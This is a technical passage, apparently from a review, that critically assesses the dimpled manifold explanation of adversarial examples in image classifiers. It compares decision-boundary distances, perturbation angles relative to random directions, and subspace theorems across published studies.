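The dimpled account predicts that the boundary approaches the data early in training. Shamir and colleagues' drawings of small networks show this, but their evidence from photographs is much weaker. An independent group found that the first round of training moves the boundary away from the data.

### Networks small enough to draw

Shamir and colleagues used a network with a single hidden layer of 4,000 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the coordinates plus a constant, its bias, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise (an operation called a ReLU). The network then adds up the neurons' outputs, each multiplied by a fixed random weight. The training points lay on a line at height 0.5 in a square, or on a plane at height 0.5 in a cube. After 200 epochs, or passes through the training data, the boundary ran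 close to the points, and the gradients at the points were all roughly vertical.

This is good evidence that training moved the boundary, because in so few dimensions a random boundary has no strong tendency to start near the data. It is weaker evidence about why the boundary moved. If the starting weights follow the usual default of the software library PyTorch, and the output weights are −1 or 1, the untrained network in the cube typically has a score of about 20, positive or negative, at the centre of the plane, and a vertical slope of about 15. That puts the boundary about 1.3 above or below the plane, outside the cube, so the network gives most points the same label.

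To classify both colours, training has to lower the scores and make them change sign across the plane. If the slope stays at 15 and a red point ends up with a score of 1, the boundary is 1/15 (about 0.07) away from it. Shrinking the scores can therefore bring the boundary close to the plane without any increase in the slope.

Training can also change the slope here, because the plane doesn't pass through the origin. Every training point has height 0.5, and a first-layer weight changes in proportion to its input, so each neuron's vertical weight changes half as much as its bias. If the same neurons stay active, an update that raises the score at the centre of the plane by 1 also raises the vertical slope there by 0.5/(1 + 3 × 0.5²), or 0.29. But an update that lowers the score of a blue point lowers the slope in the same proportion, so with alternating clusters the changes should largely cancel.

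The height in these runs is effectively the added constant input that would make a good test of the dimpled account. Shamir and colleagues' drawings can't show the result of that test, because the arrows show each gradient's direction but not its size.

If the plane passed through the origin, the vertical weights would receive no updates, because their input would always be zero. Melamed and colleagues ran a two-dimensional version of this case, with seven points on a diagonal line through the origin and 100 hidden neurons. The trained boundary again passed close to the points, both in this network and in a five-layer one. Training couldn't have changed the first-layer weights perpendicular to the line, so a boundary can pass close to the data without those weights being learned.

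The height of the plane matters much less in high dimensions. If CIFAR10 images lay on a flat 128-dimensional sheet that missed the origin, training would update the weights along only one of the 2,944 directions perpendicular to the sheet.

### Distances during training on real images

Shamir and colleagues merged CIFAR10's ten classes into two by separating the odd-numbered classes from the even-numbered ones. One label covered aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships, and the other covered cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks. This arbitrary grouping should produce many alternating clusters, where dimples are most useful. At the end of each epoch, they attacked 100 random training images and averaged the distances at which the predicted label flipped. In the 2021 version, this average fell during the first epochs and then stayed roughly level. In the 2022 version, they tracked this distance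 in a ResNet50.

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues published similar measurements in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a year before the dimpled manifold paper. They estimated distances with DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation. Their main example was a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, with 1,000 images sampled in each epoch.

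Before the first update, the images were very close to the boundary. After one epoch, the average distance jumped to its highest value. It then dropped quickly over the next few epochs, then more slowly, and was still falling at epoch 40. Training and test images were about equally far from the boundary throughout.

The long decline fits the claim that training brings the boundary closer to the data, but the initial jump does not. Under the dimpled manifold hypothesis, the boundary starts at a random position and moves toward the data, whereas here it started very close to the data and at first moved away. The 2021 curve from Shamir and colleagues begins at the end of the first epoch, so it would miss a jump like this. The early fall in their curve, which they present as the clinging phase, may be the decline that follows the jump.

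Mickisch and colleagues also found that misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and that the misclassified images got closer as training went on. This fits the idea that misclassified images attract the boundary. Some of them end up just past it on the correct side, which also lowers the average distance for correctly classified images. But this effect couldn't fully explain the general decline in distance that the researchers saw among correctly classified images.

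These results count against the view that the boundary tilts because of overfitting. The distance fell most in the early epochs, when test error was also falling considerably. Overfitting would have raised the test error. A shortage of neurons can't explain the decline either, because the same architectures kept their boundaries much further from the data when Mickisch and colleagues replaced half of each training batch with PGD examples. On MNIST, the distance even rose slightly during this training.

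They concluded that training creates the closeness and that initialisation does not determine it. This conclusion is too strong, because the boundary was already very close in their own networks before training. Their evidence for the decline is also weaker for photographs than for simple pictures, because they report the same pattern on CIFAR10 but left the CIFAR10 graphs for a later version.

Shamir and colleagues also cite a precedent for training in two phases. They say Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) showed that a network first gains information about its inputs and only later about the desired outputs. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, describe the finding as a first phase in which the hidden layers gain information about both inputs and outputs, and a second in which they lose information about the inputs. The precedent therefore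 does not match the sequence that Shamir and colleagues describe.

Saxe and colleagues also found that the second phase appeared in networks of tanh neurons but not in networks of ReLU neurons. Tanh outputs always lie between −1 and 1. As the weights grow, nearly all of these outputs end up near −1 or 1, where they carry less information about the input. ReLU outputs have no upper limit. The toy network and ResNet50 both use ReLUs, and neither phase concerns the position of the boundary, so the comparison gives the dimpled account almost no support.

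### How close is an untrained boundary?

In high dimensions, a boundary can be close to nearly every image without any training. This is due to concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional points to lie near the middle in any given direction. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, each coordinate of a random point has a standard deviation of only 1/√n, so any flat boundary through the centre passes close to almost every point.

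Gilmer and colleagues proved a result of this kind for their concentric spheres. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of the order of z/√n, where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability μ. For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so the estimate is 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.006 in 150,528. This bound doesn't depend on how the model works or was trained. The average distance is greatest when the errors form a single cap around one pole, but in high dimensions even a small cap reaches almost to the equator, where most of the points are.

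A rough calculation extends the idea to image datasets. Take a flat boundary that passes through the average image in a random direction. If two images are typically a distance D apart, the average distance from an image to this boundary is about 0.56·D/√n. Using the distances between images that Shamir gave in Heidelberg, this comes to about 0.2 for all three datasets:

| Dataset | Distance between two images | Average distance to a random flat boundary | Adversarial distance of the trained network |
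|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 9 | 0.18 | 1.01 |
| CIFAR10 | 19 | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet | 132 | 0.19 | 0.149 |

The trained MNIST and CIFAR10 boundaries are further from the images than a random one would be. The ImageNet boundary is slightly closer, but an ImageNet network has a thousand classes, so an attack can choose among many boundaries. The calculation also explains why adversarial distances don't grow with image size, a fact Shamir presented as support for his model. D grows roughly in proportion to √n, so the ratio stays about the same.

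Many untrained networks are nearly linear over the distances relevant to adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, by Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), proves this for networks of fixed depth with random weights, provided that no layer is extremely narrow compared with the widest. For any given input, the output very probably changes sign after a step along the gradient whose length is at most a constant times the input's length divided by √n. The constant grows with depth. If depth grows fast enough with n, the output becomes nearly the same for every input and the adversarial examples disappear. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and are fragile for the same reason.

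The small initial distance that Shamir and colleagues observed on CIFAR10 is therefore expected of a random network. But a random boundary is useless for classification, so these results don't explain why the boundary stays close as the network becomes accurate. On real images, the boundary doesn't have to stay close. Gilmer and colleagues found a flat boundary that cuts off 1% of MNIST digits and is on average 6.59 away from a digit, whereas a convolutional network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. The sphere theorem doesn't carry over to MNIST because digits vary much more in some directions than in others, and a boundary perpendicular to a direction of high variation can be far from most of the data.

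Another of their experiments shows that training can create adversarial examples. They gave a simple network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, starting weights that separated the two spheres perfectly. After 1,000 steps of training, its average loss on new points had fallen, but the boundary now crossed the spheres in a few directions, producing adversarial examples. This isn't clinging in Shamir's sense, because a sphere has only one perpendicular direction at each point.

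### Weights that training never changes

Melamed, with Yehudai and Vardi, later derived large perpendicular gradients from the training process itself, in a setting simple enough for proofs. The data lie in a flat k-dimensional subspace that passes through the origin of the n-dimensional input space. The network has m hidden ReLU neurons and no biases:

N(x) = u₁·relu(w₁·x) + … + u_m·relu(w_m·x)

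Each entry of the first-layer weight vectors wᵢ is initially drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1/n. Each output weight uᵢ is set randomly to 1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. Training minimizes the logistic loss by gradient descent, with or without random batches.

The argument has three steps:

1. For one training image x, the gradient of the loss with respect to wᵢ is a number multiplied by x. The number is zero if the neuron is inactive. After any amount of training, wᵢ therefore equals its starting value plus a combination of training images.
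2. Every training image lies in the subspace, and so does every combination of them. The part of wᵢ perpendicular to the subspace never changes.
3. At an image x, the perpendicular part of the network's gradient is the sum of uᵢ times the perpendicular part of wᵢ, taken over the active neurons. Training determines which neurons are active, but it does so without using the perpendicular parts, so these are still independent random vectors.

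If a fraction p of the neurons is active, the sum in step 3 has n − k entries, each with variance p/n, so its length is about √(p(n − k)/n). Melamed and colleagues prove that the length is at least √(p(n − k)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − e^(−(n−k)/16). With n = 3,072, k = 128 and half the neurons active, the typical length is 0.69 and the lower bound is 0.49. Neither value depends on the number of training images or the arrangement of their labels.

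A large gradient at one point doesn't guarantee a nearby adversarial example, so they prove a second theorem about perturbations. It requires n − k to be at least 32(m − 1)·log(m²n). Let q be the fraction of neurons that are active at x and have an output weight whose sign opposes the current label. With high probability, there is then a perpendicular perturbation that flips the label and has a length of at most

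8√2 · |N(x)| · (1/q) · √(n/(n − k)).

Its direction is the same for every image, except that it reverses between the two classes. It is the sum of the perpendicular weights of the neurons with negative output weights, minus the sum for those with positive output weights. This shared direction gives the dimpled picture its common "up" and "down", and in this setting it comes entirely from the random starting weights.

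The second theorem mainly describes how distances scale, not how actual networks behave. With the CIFAR10 dimensions above, its width condition allows at most eight neurons. If a quarter of the neurons oppose the label, the bound is 46 times the score, so for a score of 1 it is more than twice the typical distance between two images. Melamed and colleagues describe the width condition as a limitation of their proof technique. The first theorem has no such condition and is more useful.

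### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If the perpendicular gradient is left over from initialisation, smaller starting weights should shrink it. Melamed and colleagues prove that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the perpendicular gradient is at most β√(2p(n − k)). Reducing β from the usual 1/√n to 1/(n√2) brings the gradient down to at most 1/√n, or 0.018 for CIFAR10. A perpendicular perturbation then has to be roughly as long as the image.

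L2 regularisation, a penalty on the squared size of the weights, also works. It multiplies the perpendicular weights by 1 − ηλ at each step, where η is the step size and λ is the strength of the penalty, and the training images produce no gradient that counteracts this. But it can be very slow. The MNIST classifier of Shamir and colleagues was trained with η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001 for about 12,000 steps, which would shrink such weights by only about 1%. Reaching the bound of 1/√n would take about 3.7 million steps.

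The experimental results match the theory. In the drawings with one- and two-dimensional data, smaller starting weights or a penalty moved the boundary much further away in the perpendicular direction, and in some cases left it almost at right angles to the data. All the networks compared in each drawing had reached the same minimum score on the training points, so at least on these simple datasets, learning the labels did not require steep perpendicular slopes.

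Melamed and colleagues also trained a three-layer network on MNIST digits projected onto 32 dimensions, and reduced only the starting weights of its first layer. Unrestricted attacks and attacks restricted to the perpendicular directions then needed longer perturbations, while attacks within the 32 dimensions hardly changed. This is more convincing evidence for the mechanism than a distance curve, because the researchers changed the proposed cause and saw the effect change too.

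### What the theorem supports and what it replaces

The theorem supports the geometry of the 2021 hypothesis. Near the data, the boundary's height above or below the subspace is roughly the network's score divided by the perpendicular slope. If the score changes sign from cluster to cluster while the slope persists, the boundary passes above some clusters and below others. A dimpled boundary therefore needs only a learned score on the data and a slope left over from initialisation. For flat data, this replaces the 2022 explanation that training develops the steep slope because a steep slope makes learning easier.

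However, the theorem does not establish a clinging phase. For a mid-grey image, an untrained network of this kind typically has a score of about 0.35 and a total gradient of about 0.7, so the boundary is about 0.5 away. If training raises the score to 5 while the perpendicular slope stays at 0.69, it pushes the boundary out to about 7 away in the perpendicular direction. This may also partly explain the jump that Mickisch and colleagues saw after the first epoch. The toy network behaved differently because its output weights were so large that its scores started at around 20 and had to shrink. So whether the boundary moves in or out can depend on the scale of the starting weights, which the dimpled account leaves out.

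Leftover slopes alone are not enough to explain real networks. Suppose a CIFAR10 network gives the correct class a lead of 5, which corresponds to 99.3% confidence between two classes, and an attack succeeds at a distance of 0.30. The average slope over that distance must be about 17, roughly 24 times the leftover value. Real training evidently produces steep gradients, as Shamir and colleagues claim. Later layers can produce them even when parts of the first layer never change, because they multiply the first layer's output. But larger scores are a simpler reason for steepness than easier bending. Multiplying every score by ten makes a network more confident and ten times steeper in every direction without moving the boundary.

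The leftover slopes also fail to explain transfer, because two networks with independent random starting weights would have unrelated perpendicular directions.

### Curved data and later work

The proof depends on the data being flat, because on a curved manifold training also changes weights in perpendicular directions. The points of a circle, for example, span the whole plane, so training changes the weights in every direction within it. Melamed and colleagues describe extending the result to curved manifolds as an open problem.

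Real images are somewhere between flat and fully spread out. According to Melamed and colleagues, 216 directions contain 95% of the variance in CIFAR10, which leaves 5% for the other 2,856. The weights in those other directions still receive small updates. *Adversarial Vulnerability as a Consequence of On-Manifold Inseparibility* adds that this slow learning makes a network fragile when the high-variance directions can't separate the classes, so the best classifier needs the low-variance ones. Longer training should then eventually move the boundary away from the data, but the distances Mickisch and colleagues measured kept falling, unlike those in Shamir's 2023 curve. The networks and datasets differed, so the conflict remains unresolved.

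*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) proves that ordinarily trained networks can be accurate on data from a union of low-dimensional manifolds and still have both on-manifold and off-manifold adversarial examples. As the dimensions grow, its upper bound on the largest change to any single pixel goes to zero for off-manifold perturbations but not for on-manifold ones. In Euclidean length, the on-manifold bound is comparable or slightly smaller. Upper bounds don't determine which kind of perturbation is shorter, but these suggest that the advantage of leaving the manifold may depend on the norm, whereas the dimpled account uses Euclidean distance.

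*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of boundaries after training. For each of 100 correctly classified CIFAR10 test images, the team found the shortest adversarial perturbation, then the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with the number of directions, and the boundary usually stayed close between those directions too. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images and flattened it, and the training method mattered much more than the architecture or the accuracy. An untrained network's geometry therefore can't fully explain where the boundary ends up.

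The 50 directions also complicate the picture of a thin sheet with shallow dimples. If the boundary near an image were nearly flat, the shortest perturbation would point straight at it, and perpendicular directions would run alongside it without reaching it soon. With ten classes, up to nine such sheets could surround an image, too few to explain 50 short perpendicular perturbations. The boundary must therefore bend around the image in many directions, which a drawing with a single perpendicular axis cannot show.

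## Are the perturbations more perpendicular than chance?

In thousands of dimensions, almost any perturbation points mostly away from the manifold, so a perturbation's measured angle is informative only when compared with that of a random direction. A drawing with a single perpendicular axis obscures this because a perturbation along that axis looks significant.

### The angle of a random direction

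Let r be a vector whose n entries are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. It is equally likely to point in any direction, so we can rotate the axes until the first k span the tangent space without changing the distribution of r. Its on-manifold component is then (r₁, …, r_k, 0, …, 0). Each squared entry averages 1, so the squared length is about k for the on-manifold component and about n for the whole vector. The on-manifold component therefore has about k/n of the squared length, and the norm ratio R is about √(n/k).

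Shamir and colleagues give essentially this derivation in an appendix. They approximate the average of a quotient by the quotient of two averages, which introduces a small error. For MNIST, where k is only 16, the exact average is 7.3 rather than 7. For the other datasets the difference is under 1%.

### One dataset out of three

To measure R, they attacked correctly classified test images with Euclidean PGD, projected each perturbation onto the autoencoder's tangent space, and averaged the ratios. The classifiers were a small fully connected network for MNIST, a seven-layer convolutional network for CIFAR10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. Both versions of the paper report the same ratios. The shares and angles below are approximate because they are calculated from the average ratios.

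| Dataset | Measured R | Random R | Measured on-manifold share of squared length | Random share | Measured angle to the manifold | Random angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.68 | 7.00 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 74.2° | 81.8° |
| CIFAR10 | 5.59 | 4.90 | 3.2% | 4.2% | 79.7° | 78.2° |
| ImageNet | 5.50 | 6.48 | 3.3% | 2.4% | 79.5° | 81.1° |

Only the CIFAR10 perturbations are more perpendicular to the manifold than a random direction would be, and only by a degree and a half. On ImageNet, the on-manifold share of the perturbations is about 40% larger than that of a random direction, and on MNIST it is more than three times as large.

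These differences are probably not due to chance. The on-manifold share of a single random direction varies by only about 0.5 percentage points for CIFAR10 and 0.06 for ImageNet. An average over many images should vary even less, unless the perturbations for different images all point in nearly the same direction. Compared with random directions, the CIFAR10 perturbations seem to lie slightly more off the manifold and the ImageNet perturbations slightly more on it, at least for the manifolds defined by the autoencoders.

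Shamir and colleagues say that a ratio above the random value indicates an actual preference for off-manifold directions, and that any ratio above √2 means an angle of more than 45 degrees to the manifold. The perturbations for all three datasets easily exceed 45 degrees, which justifies the phrase "roughly perpendicular". But random vectors also exceed it, so this is no evidence that training turned the gradients away from the manifold.

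They explain the MNIST result by noting that a linear classifier can handle MNIST, and they compare it with an artificial linear dataset for which they had measured a ratio of about 1. That explanation doesn't work for ImageNet, because no linear classifier on raw pixels comes close to a ResNet50's accuracy on photographs. They don't comment on the ImageNet result.

The ratios also indicate how steep the individual directions are. If a perturbation follows the gradient, the slope along a typical on-manifold direction, divided by the slope along a typical perpendicular one, is

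√((n/k − 1) / (R² − 1)).

This comes to 2.0 for MNIST, 0.87 for CIFAR10 and 1.2 for ImageNet, so perpendicular directions are slightly steeper than on-manifold ones for CIFAR10 and less steep for MNIST and ImageNet. The total perpendicular slope is large mainly because there are many perpendicular directions, as in the variant of the sine example with 400 perpendicular coordinates of slope 1.

### The baseline depends on k

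Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoders may overestimate k. If so, the true R is higher than the measured one, but the ratio for a random direction is also higher, so the perturbations aren't necessarily more perpendicular relative to chance than the measurements indicate.

The effect could be large. Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of natural images within single CIFAR10 classes. They got about 10 from how evenly the variance is spread over different directions, and about 20 from distances to the two nearest neighbours, though they warn that the second method tends to underestimate. If the dimension k is 20, a random direction would have a ratio of 12.4 on CIFAR10 and 87 on ImageNet.

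The measured CIFAR10 ratio is the one result that favours the dimpled account, but a better estimate of the manifold could put it below chance. The outcome depends on where the on-manifold 3.2% lies. Suppose the true tangent space consists of 20 of the autoencoder's 128 dimensions. If the 3.2% is spread evenly over the 128, the true on-manifold share is 0.5% and R is 14.1, still slightly above chance. If all of it lies within the 20, R stays at 5.59, less than half the random value.

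### Attacks along the manifold and away from it

Shamir and colleagues made two further measurements to support the claim that the perturbations are perpendicular to the manifold. First, they projected the attack's gradient at every step, either onto the tangent space (on-manifold) or onto the directions perpendicular to it (off-manifold). On-manifold attacks had to go 3.6 to 6.2 times as far as unrestricted ones, but off-manifold attacks had to go only 2 to 4% further. Second, they added only the on-manifold component of an ordinary perturbation to the image. This produced 8% of the full change in the logits on MNIST, 4% on CIFAR10 and 2% on ImageNet. They conclude that the off-manifold component was mainly responsible for changing the classification.

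These results largely repeat the measurement of R, so they add little separate evidence. The following calculation, which is in neither version of the paper, assumes that the network is nearly linear over such short distances. Let g be the gradient of the logit difference that the attack tries to reverse, g_on and g_off its two components, and m the change needed to reach the boundary.

1. An unrestricted attack follows g and has length m/‖g‖. Since it is parallel to g, its norm ratio is R = ‖g‖/‖g_on‖.
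2. An on-manifold attack follows g_on and has length m/‖g_on‖, which is R times the unrestricted length.
3. An off-manifold attack has length m/‖g_off‖, which is 1/√(1 − 1/R²) times the unrestricted length.
4. The on-manifold component of the unrestricted attack produces a fraction ‖g_on‖²/‖g‖² of the total change, which is 1/R².

R alone therefore predicts all the other results:

| Dataset | Unrestricted distance | On-manifold distance | Ratio of the two | Predicted ratio, R | On-manifold effect | Predicted effect, 1/R² |
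|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.01 | 3.68 | 3.64 | 3.68 | 8% | 7.4% |
| CIFAR10 | 0.30 | 1.87 | 6.2 | 5.59 | 4% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.149 | 0.849 | 5.7 | 5.50 | 2% | 3.3% |

The off-manifold distances were 1.05, 0.305 and 0.152, which were 4.0%, 1.7% and 2.0% longer than the unrestricted distances. The predicted increases were 3.9%, 1.6% and 1.7%.

The step size may explain most of the gap in the CIFAR10 distances. The attack stops at the first wrong label, so on average it overshoots the boundary by about half a step. For CIFAR10, the steps were 0.12 long in the unrestricted attack and 1.2 in the on-manifold one. Subtracting half a step from each distance lowers the ratio from 6.2 to 5.3. The same correction gives 3.6 for MNIST and 5.5 for ImageNet.

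The ImageNet effect fits less well. In the experiment that measured it, a single step was 0.8 long, more than five times the average distance to the boundary, and the network may not be linear that far from the image. The published formula also appears to measure the effect at the autoencoder's reconstruction, where the gradient may differ from the one at the original image.

A network with a randomly oriented gradient would give similar results. On-manifold attacks on it would have to go 7, 4.9 and 6.5 times as far as unrestricted ones on the three datasets, and the on-manifold effects would be 2.0%, 4.2% and 2.4%. On MNIST and ImageNet, on-manifold attacks are easier than attacks restricted to a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. The close agreement with the random-gradient figures suggests that trained networks stay nearly linear over adversarial distances, a question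 Bartlett and colleagues left open.

### How far is the boundary along the manifold?

The dimpled account predicts that the on-manifold distances themselves are long. In the sine example, the boundary crosses the data line halfway between the cat and the guacamole. Based on the distances Shamir gave in Heidelberg, half the average distance between two images is about 4.5 for MNIST, 9.5 for CIFAR10 and 66 for ImageNet. The on-manifold attack needed a distance of 3.68 on MNIST, which is close to halfway. It needed 1.87 on CIFAR10, about a fifth of the halfway distance, and 0.849 on ImageNet, just over 1% of it.

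Shamir and colleagues acknowledge that the on-manifold perturbations on ImageNet are too small to change the picture noticeably. An attack that makes a network classify a white shark as a goldfish without visibly changing the shark is an ordinary adversarial example, yet every step follows the supposed manifold. Perhaps the ImageNet network is also fragile along the manifold, or perhaps many of the autoencoder's 3,584 directions don't belong to the manifold, in which case the attack wasn't on-manifold and the measured R isn't reliable either. A random 3,584-dimensional subspace would have allowed an attack of length 0.97, so this result hardly depends on what the autoencoder learned.

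(The MNIST result has the opposite weakness. The attack moves within a flat tangent space, and a perturbation of length 3.68 is long enough to leave a curved manifold.)

*Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) gives a reason to expect gentle slopes along the data. If inputs with d coordinates lie near a flat subspace and are up to about √d apart, the average slope on the line between two of them should be about 1/√d. A perpendicular slope of constant size would then be much larger when d is large. But the slope at the endpoints of a line can be much larger than the average along it. On ImageNet, the network's slope along the estimated tangent space is about 78 times what it would need to be to reach the decision boundary halfway to another image.

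### Artificial images on a known surface

The 2021 version of the paper contains much stronger evidence for perpendicular gradients, from artificial images that lie on an exactly known manifold. Shamir and colleagues took random points in a 128-dimensional cube and divided the cube into two classes with a flat boundary. They mapped the points to images with 3,072 entries using a linear mapping alone, a linear mapping followed by trigonometric functions, or a linear mapping followed by Chebyshev polynomials. After training a network, they took a single PGD step toward the opposite class from each of 100 new images, and repeated this for three random initialisations.

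| Mapping | Network accuracy | Measured R | Random R | On-manifold share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97% | 1.0001 | 4.9 | 99.98% |
| Trigonometric | 94% | 32.77 | 4.9 | 0.09% |
| Polynomial | 93% | 18.11 | 4.9 | 0.3% |

The on-manifold share of the perturbation is about 45 times smaller than chance on one curved surface and about 14 times smaller on the other. Autoencoder error cannot account for this, so when a network is trained on curved low-dimensional data, its adversarial perturbations can be much closer to perpendicular than chance.

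It is less clear how much this implies about photographs, because the ratio depends on the mapping. Shamir and colleagues mention that some carefully chosen parameters gave ratios above 100, though rarely. Stretching is one possible reason. If a mapping moves the image twice as far for the same change in the cube, the slope along the surface halves, but the perpendicular slope needn't change, so R can nearly double. Applying the result to natural images would require knowing how much their manifold is stretched between classes.

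The paper also concedes that changing the order of the pixels changes the ratios of convolutional networks. Reordering the pixels of every image in the same way leaves all lengths and angles in the data unchanged, including the shape of the manifold and the values of n and k, so the change in R must come from the way a convolutional network combines neighbouring pixels. The mismatch between a small k and a large n therefore can't be the whole explanation.

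The 2022 version drops these experiments but still compares MNIST with "the linear synthetic case in which the ratio was 1", which no longer appears in the paper. The new drawings in two and three dimensions also use flat data, but their gradients are nearly vertical. This is probably because the classes alternate in the drawings, whereas a single flat boundary separated them in the linear experiment.

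### The linear result and the subspace theorem

Shamir and colleagues expected the ratio of about 1 in the linear experiment. They argue that when a flat boundary can separate flat data, the network gains nothing from leaving the manifold, so its gradient should lie within the manifold. This seems to conflict with the later theorem of Melamed and colleagues, under which such a network keeps the perpendicular slope of its random starting weights, whether or not that slope is useful. A ratio of 1.0001 means that the perpendicular part of the gradient was only 1.4% as long as the on-manifold part.

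The two results can both be right, because the theorem sets a minimum for the perpendicular slope, while R compares that slope with the slope along the data. With a typical leftover slope of 0.69, a slope of 50 along the data would give R = 1.0001. A slope that steep is plausible if the images differ very little in the direction that separates the classes. For example, a score of 5 at a distance of 0.1 from the boundary requires a slope of 50. The paper doesn't report the slopes, so this explanation is a guess.

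Weight decay (L2 regularisation) could also have removed the leftover slope. Srinivas and colleagues cite the standard result that a linear model trained with weight decay has weights that are a combination of the training inputs. If the inputs lie in a flat subspace, so do the weights, and the model has no slope perpendicular to it. In a neural network, weight decay works gradually. With the learning rate of 0.02 and decay of 0.01 that Shamir and colleagues used for their low-dimensional networks, it would take about 23,000 steps to shrink unused weights a hundredfold.

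The architecture may also matter. The theorem assumes a fully connected first layer, in which every neuron receives the whole image. A convolutional filter receives only small patches. These patches can vary in every direction even when the whole images lie in a flat subspace, so training can change all of the filter's weights.

A perpendicular gradient doesn't require dimples either, because the angle between the gradient and the data depends on how the data bend as well as on how the boundary does. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) constructed a closed curve along the edges of a cube in any number of dimensions. About half of the curve's length is parallel to the first axis and the rest is perpendicular to it. The label depends only on the sign of the first coordinate. They proved that the two-layer classifier with the widest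 margin makes no errors and that its gradient always points along the first axis. The gradient is therefore exactly perpendicular to the data on about half of the curve, even though the boundary is flat and, for most of those points, half a unit away.

### Measurements by other groups

Bordt and colleagues also measured the angle on six image datasets, for a different purpose. Gradients are a popular way to explain which parts of an image a network relied on, and the group wanted to know whether gradients closer to the manifold make better explanations. They took the gradient of the predicted class's logit and divided the length of its on-manifold part by its total length, which gives 1/R.

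Their most reliable test used artificial digits on a known ten-dimensional manifold in a 1,024-dimensional space. They produced the digits with a decoder trained on MNIST, so they could compute the tangent space exactly. Adversarial perturbations for a convolutional network with over 99% accuracy had an average on-manifold fraction of 0.31 (R ≈ 3.2), compared with 0.10 (R ≈ 10.1) for a random direction. Autoencoder errors could not have affected this result, so the shortfall that Shamir and colleagues found on MNIST is probably real.

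They report that the gradients were closer to the manifold than expected by chance on all six datasets. The result for chest X-rays is doubtful, because the dimensions they give imply a random fraction of 0.35, not the 0.20 they used. For CIFAR10, they used a code of 144 numbers and a VGG16, an older convolutional network, with 94.1% accuracy. In a small sample of images from their user study, the on-manifold fraction averaged 0.27, compared with 0.22 for a random direction. This corresponds to an R of about 3.7, below the chance value of 4.6, whereas Shamir and colleagues found a ratio above chance.

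The noise experiment of Srinivas and colleagues supports Shamir's side on CIFAR10, since their standard network was more sensitive to perpendicular noise than to on-manifold noise. In a nearly linear network, the typical effect of random noise within a subspace is proportional to the gradient's length in that subspace, divided by the square root of the number of dimensions. Greater sensitivity to perpendicular noise therefore means that

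‖g_off‖/√(n − k) > ‖g_on‖/√k,

which is the same condition as R > √(n/k). If the noise was too large for the linear approximation to hold, the experiment is weaker evidence about the gradient.

The choice of images may explain the disagreement. Bordt and colleagues trained and tested their CIFAR10 classifier on images that had passed through the autoencoder, so every image lay exactly on the estimated manifold. The other two groups used the original photographs, which keep the fine detail that an autoencoder discards. Steep slopes off the manifold could help a network use that detail, which is missing from the reconstructed images. This explanation would favour the non-robust features account, because the dimpled manifold account predicts steep perpendicular slopes even when the data lie exactly on the manifold. However, the networks and autoencoders also differed, so a fair test would train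 the same network on both kinds of image and compare the ratios.

Bordt and colleagues also tracked the on-manifold fraction during training on the artificial digits. It started at the random value, rose quickly in the first steps, then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely, but remained well above chance. The decline fits the claim that fitting the labels makes perpendicular gradients steeper, though flatter slopes along the manifold would also lower the fraction. The early rise is harder for the dimpled account to explain, because the gradient became more aligned with the manifold just when the boundary should have been coming to lie along it. Adversarial training prevented the decline and brought the fraction to 0.68.

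Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) used better models of the manifold in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*. They studied attacks that use a trained classifier to reconstruct faces like those in its private training data. They took the manifold to be the set of faces that an image generator can produce, and their generators included StyleGAN, which makes realistic high-resolution portraits. During the attacks, they compared the gradient of the classifier's loss with the generator's tangent space. In both the low- and high-resolution tests, the gradients were slightly closer to the tangent space than random vectors were, and the angle hardly changed as the classifier became more confident.

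Peng and colleagues regard this alignment as poor, and the gradient is nearly perpendicular to the manifold. But a random direction would be about as perpendicular, so the result isn't evidence that the classifiers' gradients point off the manifold more than chance would predict. The measurement doesn't rule out dimples either, because it used generated faces, and dimples should form around a classifier's training images.

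## Do adversarial examples lie off the manifold, and does projection remove them?

Adversarial examples on the data manifold don't by themselves contradict the dimpled manifold hypothesis, which concerns whether the shorter route to the decision boundary runs along the manifold or off it. In the sine example with a = 20, the cat reaches the boundary after moving a distance of 1 along the data line, but only 0.05 straight down. Later writers are often unclear about this. Salvatore and colleagues, for instance, argue that leaving the manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples because Stutz and colleagues found some on it. This is a fair objection to the claim that all adversarial examples are off-manifold, but Shamir and colleagues don't claim that.

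### Directions in which images vary a lot or a little

Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, tried to measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from on-manifold examples. For each CIFAR10 class, they ranked the 3,072 principal directions by how much the training images vary along each. They treated the directions with the most variance as the manifold and those with the least as off-manifold. They then attacked a network with 92.14% accuracy on clean images, using Euclidean PGD restricted to some of these directions.

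| Directions available to the attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The 500 with the most variance | 12% |
| The 500 with the least variance | 22% |
| All 3,072 | 5.27% |

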